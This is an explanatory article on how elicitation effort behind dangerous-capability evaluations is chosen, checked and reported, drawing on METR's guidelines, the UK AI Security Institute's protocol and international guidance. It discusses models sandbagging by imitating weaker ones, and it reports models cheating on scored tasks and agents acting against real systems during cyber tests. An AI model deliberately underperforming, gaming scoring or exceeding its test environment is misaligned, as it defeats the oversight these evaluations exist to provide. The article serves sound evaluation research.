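# Auditing and reporting the elicitation effort behind dangerous-capability evaluations

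## Why an evaluation score depends on the effort behind it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Most of these tests concern offensive cyber work (such as finding exploitable flaws in software), help with biological or chemical weapons, or a model's ability to carry out long tasks with no human directing it. Evaluators can't cause the real harm, so they write stand-in tasks, let the model attempt them and report how many it solved. A common format in cyber testing is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a piece of text somewhere in a practice computer system.

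Developers run such tests on their own models, usually before release. Governments and private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, run them too. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, tests models from the large companies before and after release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues for outside testing partly because outsiders have no conflict of interest and partly because they may find things the developer missed.

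### From a score to a decision

Several large developers have published safety policies that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

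OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study. If the scores stayed below the preset levels, it can instead conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend "no further action", so a low score can end the inquiry.

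A developer can also conclude without proof that a model may be dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, given internal test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to be released to the public, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Outsiders mostly learn of test results through the model report, which a developer publishes with a model and tends to call a model card or system card.

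### The layers of elicitation

How well a trained model performs depends on what the evaluator asks, what the model may use and how long it may keep trying. Elicitation is the work done after training to make a model show its full ability. Elicitation effort covers how many people did this work, for how many hours, and with which methods, how much computing power and what access to the model.

The task and scores in this example are invented. An evaluator has twenty small practice programs, each with one deliberate flaw and a secret word behind it, and the model must recover the word. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

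| Layer | What the evaluator adds | Programs solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The program's text and a bare question | 1 |
| Prompt | Advice to list possible flaws and check each | 3 |
| Tools | A command line on which to run the program | 6 |
| Scaffold | A loop that feeds back errors and keeps notes | 9 |
| Attempts | Ten tries at each program instead of one | 12 |
| Token budget | Ten times as much text per try | 14 |
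| Fine-tuning | Extra training on other practice programs | 16 |
| Removal of refusals | A version of the model that does not decline | 18 |

The prompt matters because a model that answers immediately may settle on the first flaw it finds. Tools let the model run the program instead of guessing what the program would do. But a model with only a command line issues one command and stops. To continue, it needs a scaffold, which some sources call a harness. This is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes in its list of techniques more elaborate scaffolds, which run several copies of the model that criticise one another's work.

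Evaluators measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt therefore has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Pass@10 is the fairer number if an attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked and loses nothing by failing, while pass@1 is fairer if the first failure sets off an alarm.

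The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and produce on one attempt, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It is a common measure of the computing power spent at test time. The UK institute used a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task to estimate the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the institute believes success rates without the cap would be too high for the method to give a reliable estimate.

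Fine-tuning, unlike the earlier layers, changes the model itself by training it further on examples. It can also make a score overstate the model's capability. If the evaluator had trained the model on the same twenty programs, a score of 16 might only show that the model had memorised the answers. To prevent this, the institute splits its tasks into a development set, which evaluators use to improve the elicitation, and a test set, which they use only for the final score. Prompts and scaffolds need the same split, because an evaluator can also fit them too closely to particular tasks.

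Refusals can also lower a score, because developers train models to decline harmful requests, and on an automatic test a refusal looks the same as a failure. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for scoring dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge and refusal separately because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them. METR classes refusals, along with bugs, as "spurious failures", its term for failures that have an easy general fix and provide little information about ability. The cleanest fix is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training to refuse, but an outside evaluator can do this only if the developer provides that version.

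The rows are ordered partly for convenience. Giving a model ten times the tokens does little if it has no loop in which to use them. A sensible evaluator deals with refusals early, because refusals can hide the gains from everything else.

An evaluator who stopped at the scaffold would report 9 of 20. That is under-elicitation, a score below what the model could reach because the evaluator did too little to draw the ability out. The elicitation gap is the difference between the reported score and the score that a stated, greater effort would reach. Here the gap is nine programs, measured against the full list of layers. The greater effort has to be stated because nobody knows what unlimited effort would produce. Real gaps can be large. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by about as much as multiplying the training compute by five to twenty.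 *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

When a model solves a task, it has shown that it can. One working set-up is enough, however clumsy the others were. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound: the model can do at least this much. (Even the lower bound covers only tasks like those in the test. How far it carries over to real targets is a further question, and they are careful to say so.)

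Treating a null result, in which the model did not show the capability being tested, as an upper bound on what the model can do assumes that no other prompt, scaffold or round of training within reach would have done better. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) sums up the usual view that a claim that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking". Suppose a developer's threshold in the invented task is 15 of 20. The evaluator who stopped at 9 has a null result and can correctly report that the model can score at least 9. It would be wrong to conclude that the model cannot reach 15, but the evaluator could not detect that mistake from the score alone.

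Sources differ on whether a null result can show that a model lacks a capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a system can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was the best possible. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) make a slightly weaker claim in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, where they write that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by contrast, defines elicitation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. These positions are closer than they look, because Barnett and Thiergart grant that for misuse by people, only the abilities that people can draw out matter. It is therefore possible in principle to bound what certain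 attackers could get from a model, although Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss threats or under-elicit.

OpenAI's policy treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", yet it lets low scores support a finding that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly reconciles these positions by adding safety margins and by noting that the company has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule that out. This approach works if the margin is wider than the elicitation gap, but readers cannot judge this without knowing how much effort went into the elicitation.

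A model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and more effort cannot always reveal it. Mahran proves, within a formal model of evaluation, that no test of behaviour alone can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one, however much effort the evaluator makes. Treating a null result as an upper bound on capability therefore assumes that the model is not imitating a weaker one.

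### Adequate against whom

When an evaluation asks what an attacker could get out of a model, "enough effort" means at least as much skill, money and time as the attacker could bring. Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, tests the model, and its result is an upper bound on what the real attacker could achieve if the team is the more capable of the two. The post gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skill per person. The same team could not stand in for the whole open-source community. Its result also becomes outdated as methods improve, so the developer has to repeat the test, and must keep the model secure in the meantime to be able to respond.

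An evaluation result should therefore specify the attacker it assumes. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that one model can pose very different levels of risk in the hands of a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state programme. In the invented task, a novice with an ordinary subscription and a free evening will probably not build a scaffold or pay for ten long attempts at every program. For that attacker, the score of 12 found by an evaluator who worked down to the "attempts" row is a reasonable upper bound, and it is under the threshold of 15. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the relevant score is 18, because a skilled group can fine-tune the model and train the refusals away.

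OpenAI's framework follows this logic. Its tests aim to approximate the high end of what the expected attackers could extract, using the best available scaffolds, a model that almost never refuses, and fine-tuning if the company will release the weights. For an inexperienced attacker, the AI Security Institute instead suggests taking prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. It is hard to specify what resources an attacker has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gave one policy 75% on this criterion because it ties elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers, but the graders wanted to know what the company assumed those resources to be. The resources of states are even harder to estimate because, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, the information is classified.

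Giving agents an attacker's tools can also be dangerous. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations, agents had internet access because an attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they acted against real systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. These controls make the test safer, but they may also make it a less realistic imitation of an attack.

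### Who gains from which score, and who checks

A developer has a commercial reason to accept a low score, because it can allow a release without further safeguards. Contestants in open competitions have the opposite incentive, because the higher score wins. Outside evaluators have less at stake in the score, but they have little time. The UK institute planned one to two weeks for a standard round of testing with manual elicitation, and several weeks only where earlier results caused concern. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute also has no legal power to compel companies to share models. The institute wrote in September 2026 that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

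It helps to distinguish between prescribing, checking and disclosing elicitation effort. Prescribing effort means setting out beforehand what an evaluator should try. Checking it means having someone else determine whether the effort was enough, either by reviewing the methods or through an independent re-run, in which another team repeats a published evaluation and tries to get a higher score from the same model. Disclosing it means telling readers what the evaluators did. A developer can do one without the others. For example, it might follow a demanding checklist but publish only the score, and an outsider could not tell whether a result of 9 out of 20 took an afternoon or three months.

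## METR's 2024 guidelines and the declaration they ask for

To decide when to stop eliciting, an evaluator needs a rule that others can check. METR proposed one in March 2024, in its *Guidelines for capability elicitation*. It designed the method for testing how well models do long tasks without human help, but tried to keep it general enough for other capabilities.

The score should reflect what the model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work first. METR's solution is for the evaluator to look at how the model fails. The evaluator corrects for failures that have an easy fix, since somebody will probably find it, and still counts those with no obvious fix as failures.

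METR has three reasons for not simply testing the model as supplied. A thief or an employee might modify it. Even if nobody can do that, the users of a widely released model will try many prompts and tools on it. And an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the ability. Such an adjustment is harder to hide if the evaluator is actively trying to raise the score.

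### Work on the development set

The evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps. The scaffold should be the best available. It gives the model at least a command line, room to reason in writing before it acts, and some way to manage tasks too long for its context window. The new model should not be noticeably worse at basics like these than earlier generations. An evaluator with several versions of the model or the scaffold uses the one that performs best.

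The evaluator then runs the model on the development set and sorts its failures into spurious failures, real failures, and tradeoffs. Real failures have no obvious fix, and more effort may or may not fix them. Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix may cause problems on other tasks.

| Failure | Examples from METR | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
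| Spurious | A refusal; a bug that cuts off the instructions; an unchecked answer with budget to spare | Fix or patch every one | Fix or patch every one |
| Real | Wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept; trouble using information from earlier in the task | Try in good faith to remove the cause | Let the failure stand |
| Tradeoff | Checking each step so carefully that the tokens run out | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch them | Patch if the evaluator chose that route; otherwise let the failure stand |

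Spurious bad habits are hard to distinguish from real limitations, and METR gives some tests for doing so. A bad habit is spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could notice and correct it, if GPT-4 could learn to recognise it with high accuracy, and if it recurs in mostly the same direction. For example, training can probably correct a model that always underestimates how hard the task is, but a model that misjudges how many tokens an approach will use, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, has a real limitation.

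The evaluator repeats this cycle of running, sorting and fixing until two conditions hold. No spurious failures remain on the development set, and the evaluator has either addressed all the major types of failure or addressed the top five causes and found that new types keep emerging. Without the top-five option, the work might never end, because a model that gets past one obstacle often encounters another.

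The evaluator turns to the test set only after this. Spurious failures will occur there too. For each one, the evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the mistake and let the model continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

### One transcript through the sorting

Suppose the model has 100,000 tokens to work on one of the invented practice programs with a secret word. It uses 70,000 reading every line twice, finds the flaw, and submits a wrong guess at the word without checking it, with 30,000 tokens left.

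Submitting an unchecked answer with budget left is a spurious failure. The evaluator rewinds the run to just before the submission, adds a reminder of the remaining budget and lets the model continue. The model starts to check its guess, but this takes longer than expected and it runs out of tokens. This second failure is a tradeoff, because less rereading would have helped here, but on another program a second reading might catch something important. If the evaluator had already tried to fix the habit on the development set and the fix had not carried over, the run would end here and count as a failure.

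Suppose instead that the evaluator decided during development to patch over excessive checking. It rewinds again, to the start of the second reading, and tells the model to move on. The model now has plenty of tokens. It tests its guess, sees that it is wrong, and then misunderstands how the program scrambles the word. The evaluator saw the same confusion on the development set and could not remove it through training, so this failure is real and the run scores zero.

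If the evaluator had counted the run as a success at the first mistake, it would have scored one. The guidelines permit both methods. METR's August 2024 report on OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how much the choice can matter. METR chose ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. It rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake, and continued. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six got stuck repeating much the same action until the tokens ran out. Patching gave four successes, whereas counting the runs as successes would have given ten.

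Small changes in the sorting can also greatly change a headline score. In its example protocol for a whole evaluation, METR divides tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. The easiest take one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long. The evaluator averages the model's success rate within each level and adds the seven averages to get L. The model's time horizon in hours is then H = 4^L / 60.

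In one of METR's illustrations, a model solves every task at the easiest level, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four, and none at the hardest two. This gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a reviewer judged half of the failures at those four middle levels to be spurious and counted them as successes, L would rise to 4.17 and the horizon to 5.4 hours, with no change to the model or the runs.

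### Checking the sorting

A third party can check the evaluator's sorting by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did on the test set. Under METR's guidelines, every run that counts as a failure needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer confirms that the failure was real or a tradeoff. They also confirm that the evaluator had an acceptable reason to leave it alone:

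- it never appeared on the development set;
- it was real, and the evaluator tried to fix it there without success;
- it was a tradeoff, and a fix that worked there did not carry over;
- it remained after the evaluator had addressed the five biggest causes.

Under METR's wording, a failure needs to meet only one of these two conditions. This looks like a slip, since a spurious failure would qualify merely because it had not come up during development.

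A larger problem with the check is that each of the four reasons depends on what happened on the development set, while METR proposes that the reviewer read transcripts from the test set. A reviewer can learn from those transcripts that a model failed because it misunderstood something, but not whether anyone spent a week trying to correct the misunderstanding. To find that out, the reviewer would also need the development records.

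Even so, reading transcripts catches faults that a table of scores does not show. The case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* recommends the practice to safety evaluators in general, for finding quality problems, such as refusals and tool faults, and distinctive ways in which models fail.

Some warning signs are visible in the scores. If a model gets 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous, the agent may be crashing, or a lucky guess may be enough to score well. Success rates should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest, and a model that does badly on easy tasks may need more elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the evaluator has fitted the scaffold or the training too closely to the development tasks.

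METR's most pointed red flag concerns runs that the evaluator excludes or repeats. The evaluator has some discretion over these runs, but METR does not want it used to lower the total score. Removing obstacles should help the model, so if the score is significantly lower afterwards, METR counts that as evidence that the evaluator is gaming the test.

Evaluators should also test the whole procedure on a familiar reference model, such as GPT-4, and check that the score is reasonable. An implausibly low score would suggest a fault in the procedure. METR planned to add a specific target after completing a full trial run. It also suggests, but does not require, testing the procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to underperform unless it is given a password.

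### What the evaluators declare

At the end, the researchers write a report that describes why the model fell short on each test run and explains any red flags. In it they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, which METR spells out as a belief that another team is unlikely to improve significantly on their test score. They also declare that their safety margin is sufficient, meaning that the capabilities they project for the model after more elicitation, scale or time will not fall far short of its true capabilities.

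In the declaration about easy improvements, evaluators warrant only that no known approach will predictably produce large gains. METR grants in a footnote that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that gives large gains within a week, and evaluators don't have to rule this out. METR uses the same standard in the example protocol, where elicitation is adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" raise the score. The declaration would therefore be false if the evaluators had ignored a scaffold already known to help a great deal, but not if another team found a surprising new trick.

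METR would like others to test both declarations afterwards. To test the one about easy improvements, another team tries to raise the score significantly. If it succeeds, the evaluators' forecast about other teams was wrong, but whether they broke their warrant depends on how the team raised the score. METR puts no number on "dramatically" or "significantly", so people could dispute the result. To test the safety margin, someone measures how agents actually perform later and compares that with the projection. This works only if the evaluators wrote down a projection precise enough to check.

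Setting the margin takes a lot of guesswork. In the example protocol, the evaluator adjusts the measured score for whatever might change after the test, such as several months of further elicitation or a larger training run, and compares the adjusted score with the developer's thresholds. To help make rough predictions, METR had measured how much its own elicitation improved agents. It warned that its choice of tasks might exaggerate the effect, and that a team with access to a model's weights could probably improve agents much more.

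In 2024, METR was willing to propose only one threshold, and it was very cautious. If a model's time horizon was under an hour, METR thought the risk of catastrophe was unlikely to exceed 0.1%, even after up to four times more scaling.

METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method. It also had not shown by experiment that the kinds of failure form natural groups, or that they respond to further work as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

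### Labour and discretion

The procedure requires a lot of human reading, and METR called it labour-intensive, though it hoped that a small team could do this much elicitation within a month once the team was set up and had some experience. In the example protocol, METR aims to keep the cost of each evaluation below $2 million, so a developer that ran ten a year would spend up to $20 million.

METR ran the GPT-4o agent ten times on each of 77 tasks, for a total of 770 runs, and trained annotators identified the most important mistake in 152 failed runs. Models could do some of this annotation. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, recognised unsupported jumps to a conclusion in all 20 cases METR showed it, though METR had chosen that type of mistake partly because it seemed easy to spot.

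If a developer's team spends a month without eliciting much greater capabilities, METR regards this as "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. However, the team may have missed a simple trick, and progress elsewhere may later make a difficult improvement easy. The sorting of failures can also miss improvements that do not correspond to any particular failure. Bad reasoning was the most common mistake in the GPT-4o runs, with 43 of the 152. A technique that improved the model's general reasoning might have removed many of these, but a reader could not have predicted that from the transcripts.

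The score also depends on the evaluator's judgement about which failures are spurious. METR acknowledges that the score will be too low if the evaluator counts fixable failures as real ones, and too high if it excuses failures that reflect a real limit. A developer that wants a low score benefits from the first kind of error.

Successes, like failures, can be spurious, for example when a scoring bug accepts a wrong answer. An evaluator could abuse this category to throw out inconvenient results, so METR recommends altering and re-running such a task only if the code contains a clear bug or a new human attempt shows the task to be significantly easier than the original baseline. METR has no equally firm rule to stop an evaluator from calling a fixable failure real.

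A developer may not even need to misclassify anything to get a low score. METR points out that most models are poorly equipped for long autonomous tasks because their developers trained them to be helpful assistants. They will score badly unless someone does the elicitation well. METR offers three ways to ensure this: outside evaluators do all of the elicitation, outside evaluators check the developer's report, or the developer states publicly that it did its best and whistleblowers speak up if this is misleading. A signed declaration that nobody checks amounts to the third option, which is the weakest.

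### What survived in METR's later reports

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports up to September 2026, eleven of them from 2025 and 2026. The GPT-4o report of August 2024 is close to the guidelines but already departs from them. METR classified 78 of the 152 failures as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It reported what a simple agent had achieved, rather than fixing all 78 spurious failures and publishing a corrected score. It used the share of spurious failures and the ten patched runs to indicate how much higher a better agent might score.

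Its declaration was also weaker. METR said it was not aware of any simple intervention (one taking a few hours) that would substantially improve performance, but added that better scaffolding and fine-tuning could plausibly fix many of the mistakes. A month later, METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities.

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still read failed runs, as it had for GPT-5, but it no longer corrected the main score for spurious failures. METR's main estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time, so the figure is not directly comparable with results from the 2024 formula. In its review of an earlier checkpoint of the model, METR found seven broken or ambiguous tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimate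 to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR presented this as a robustness check, but called the procedure "highly biased" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs.

METR did correct the headline estimate for spurious successes. An automatic monitor and human reviewers found 14 runs in which the model had cheated, and scoring these as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The published figure therefore included this correction but not the one that would have raised the estimate. With both choices made in the model's favour, the estimate was about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR had good grounds for disqualifying unambiguous cheating, and it published the alternative estimates, so readers can see how much its choices mattered. Under the 2024 guidelines, a drop as large as the one caused by rescoring the 14 runs would at least have called for an explanation.

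The declaration changed from a claim about the score, in 2024, to a claim about the decision. METR concluded that it was not underestimating the model "to a degree that would affect our conclusions". This is easier to defend when the score is far below the level of concern, as it was here. METR considered even a time horizon of 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The declaration also came to rely partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. As the developer, OpenAI is in the best position to know this, but it also gains from a low score, and METR had not verified the assurance.

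Limited time may partly explain why METR did less than the full procedure. The 2024 plan had allowed a month, but METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks. On November 12th it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally repeat the tests, and two days later it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September 2026 model, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks.

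The safety margin, however, became more explicit. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated from OpenAI's past progress to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, assuming no sudden break in the trend. Later measurements can test such a projection, but METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Its short report on the model (METR, 2026) included neither the three-way sorting nor the 2024 declaration.

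## The UK institute's checklist and the international guidance of 2026

METR's guidelines cover when an evaluator should stop eliciting. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute addressed a different problem. Elicitation methods were inconsistent and often failed to carry over from one model or task to another, so researchers struggled to build on each other's results. The institute responded with a protocol checklist that treats elicitation as an experiment, and its Science of Evaluations team spent two months getting the institute's research teams to follow it.

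### The UK checklist

Under the protocol, a researcher establishes a baseline, identifies the type of analysis and conducts a pilot study. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a note-keeping scaffold helps a model find flaws in the invented practice programs. The baseline could be to run the same model on the same programs, with the same token budget but only a command line. Without this baseline, the researcher couldn't tell whether a score of 9 came from the scaffold or the model.

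The type of analysis could be a test of this one scaffold or a search of many techniques for any that help. Readers need to know which, because a researcher who tries fifteen techniques will probably find one that seems to help only by chance. The pilot is a small trial that can expose a broken tool before the researcher spends the whole budget.

The checklist also covers data leakage, in which information about the test tasks gets into the elicitation. This can happen without fine-tuning, if a researcher reads a failed test run, adds a hint to the prompt and reruns the test. Even without leakage, the development tasks may differ in kind from the test tasks, and a prompt that works well on one set may not help on the other.

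According to the part of the checklist on craft, researchers should detect and fix "egregious failures", check that the model is using its tools properly, and exhaust the prompt techniques that could improve performance. Egregious failures seem similar to METR's spurious failures. Exhausting the prompt techniques is a demanding standard, since there is always another prompt to try. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms, and a working group coordinates them.

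Under the institute's rule, researchers report negative as well as positive results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. If ten techniques failed to raise a score, the list of them is also much of the evidence that the model lacks the ability. But the institute presents the rule as a way to share knowledge internally, so an outside reader may never see the list.

### The international guidance and its scope

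Much of this advice reappears in *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that includes the UK and the US. The Network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) gives July 24th, 2026 as the publication date. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who assess models for governments and businesses and will mostly run existing tests.

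The UK protocol mainly addresses the risk of underestimating models. The Network also warns that evaluators may overstate a model's ability by fitting the set-up too closely to particular tasks. It calls for elicitation even when the aim is to measure typical performance, because a badly chosen prompt would misrepresent that too. Evaluators should grade every model in the same way, but they may need to prompt each one differently. If two models get the same prompt and one does worse, the prompt may simply suit it less well.

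The guidance covers multiple-choice and open-ended questions, such as a test of hazardous biological knowledge, but leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. This is a large omission for dangerous capabilities, because capture-the-flag challenges and long autonomous tasks are both agentic. The Network says that many of its practices apply to them anyway, but it refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design, agent reliability and setting up the isolated environments in which agents run. The guidance also excludes human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with a model than with, say, an internet search.

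Interpreting results is also out of scope, so an evaluator can follow every step, get a low score and find no advice on what to conclude from it. The guidance has no equivalent of METR's declaration or safety margin, and no rule for deciding when elicitation has been sufficient.

Among the documents the Network recommends for agents is AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Network, AI 800-2 calls elicitation "performance optimisation". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on January 30th, 2026, and invited comments until March 31st. The draft covers agent systems and the analysis and reporting of results, the two subjects the Network leaves out. Its readers include companies that build or deploy AI systems, and NIST hopes it will also help buyers.

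The practices in AI 800-2 are voluntary, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early October 2026. The Network's guidance cites the initial public draft. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) observed that evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting, and asked NIST to address evaluation for certification.

### Dividing 100 tasks

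The Network's most concrete instruction is to split the tasks three ways. With 100 tasks, an evaluator could divide them like this:

| Set | Suggested size | Of 100 tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | 4 | Experiment by hand and read the model's answers |
| Tuning | 70–80% | 72 | Choose prompts, settings and other elicitation |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | 24 | Produce the final score after tuning |

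No task belongs to more than one set, and the evaluator does not look at the evaluation set during tuning. The Network considers breaking this separation "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

For example, suppose an evaluator has twenty equally good prompts, and with any of them the model has a 50% chance of solving each task, independently of the others. On the 24 evaluation tasks, each prompt will score 12 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the evaluator runs all twenty prompts and reports the best result, the expected score is about 16.5, or 69%, which is 19 percentage points too high purely because of luck.

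If the evaluator instead picks the winning prompt on the 72 tuning tasks, that prompt will score about 44 there, or 61%, which is also too high. But its expected score on the 24 fresh tasks is 12, or 50%, which is correct. In practice the inflation is often smaller, because some tasks are easy with every prompt and others are impossible with any. It is larger if the evaluator tries more prompts or writes hints after reading the failures.

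In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this error makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer that wants a low score has no reason to make it. The error can still cause a false alarm, and it distorts comparisons, since a new model correctly scored at 60% would look weaker than an older one whose score was inflated to 69%. If an attacker can try all twenty prompts on every target, however, the fairer measure is the share of tasks that at least one prompt solves, which in this example is nearly all of them.

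Holding tasks back also makes the final score less precise. With 24 tasks and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so an honest evaluator could easily get 40% or 60%. A suite of 40 tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. The Network recommends running each task several times and reporting the uncertainty. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they don't make 24 tasks more representative. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more, so an evaluator with a very large bank of tasks can tune on a smaller share.

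The exploratory set may be too small for one of its uses. The Network wants evaluators to check that their results on it roughly match published scores, in case the company running the model is serving a degraded version. A check on five tasks can catch only large faults. A model that solves half of all tasks will fail all five about 3% of the time by chance, and a score of two or three out of five is compatible with a wide range of abilities.

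### Failures on the final tasks

METR also separates development tasks from test tasks, but it has the evaluator fix or patch spurious failures on the test set. The Network reserves the evaluation set for the final run, after tuning. Suppose the model solves 10 of the 24 evaluation tasks and refuses 5 others. An evaluator following METR's guidelines could count the refusals as successes and report 15. Under the Network's guidance, the score would ordinarily stay at 10, and the evaluator would record the refusals.

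METR tries not to miss abilities that a little more work would unlock, whereas the Network is at least as concerned that the score holds on tasks nobody used for tuning. Counting failures as successes can overstate the model's ability, as METR's patched GPT-4o runs showed, while the Network's approach can understate it when an obstacle first appears in the final run.

Under the Network's guidance, evaluators who find a bug or an unexpected behaviour document it and decide whether to rerun the affected part. The guidance is less clear on whether they should do this for refusals, and the Network admits in a footnote that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended ones. A developer could probably leave the refusals in the score and still follow the guidance, provided it documented and justified its decision to keep the safeguards on. Publishing both numbers, 10 and 15, would show readers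 how much this choice affects the score.

### The record of settings

Elicitation produces many intermediate results that are not included in the final score. The Network wants evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded, and why they chose the final configuration. It also wants them to record the reason for each change and its effect on results. The record is meant to let others judge whether the final test was fair.

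Three settings deserve particular attention in a null result:

- **Reasoning effort** controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More effort generally improves performance and costs more. (The Network leaves the effect of larger token budgets on agents to the UK institute's separate studies.)
- **The provider** is the company that runs the model for the evaluator. Two providers may offer the same model with different context lengths, or one may store its weights at lower precision to save memory, so the evaluator may be testing a weaker version.
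- **Safeguards** may be on or off, and the evaluator has to justify the choice. The record also covers any jailbreaks (attempts to get around the safeguards), including the methods and their effects.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the safeguards were on and reasoning effort was at its minimum. If the record lists forty prompts but only one reasoning setting, a sceptical reader would know to look for a higher score at other reasoning settings.

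Readers may not see that record. Reasoning effort is the only one of these three settings that the Network tells evaluators to report alongside the results. The Network also tells them to document the provider and the safeguards, but they could do so in a private file. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post in a series by Network members, sets the broader aim of sharing enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

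### Checking the effort from logs

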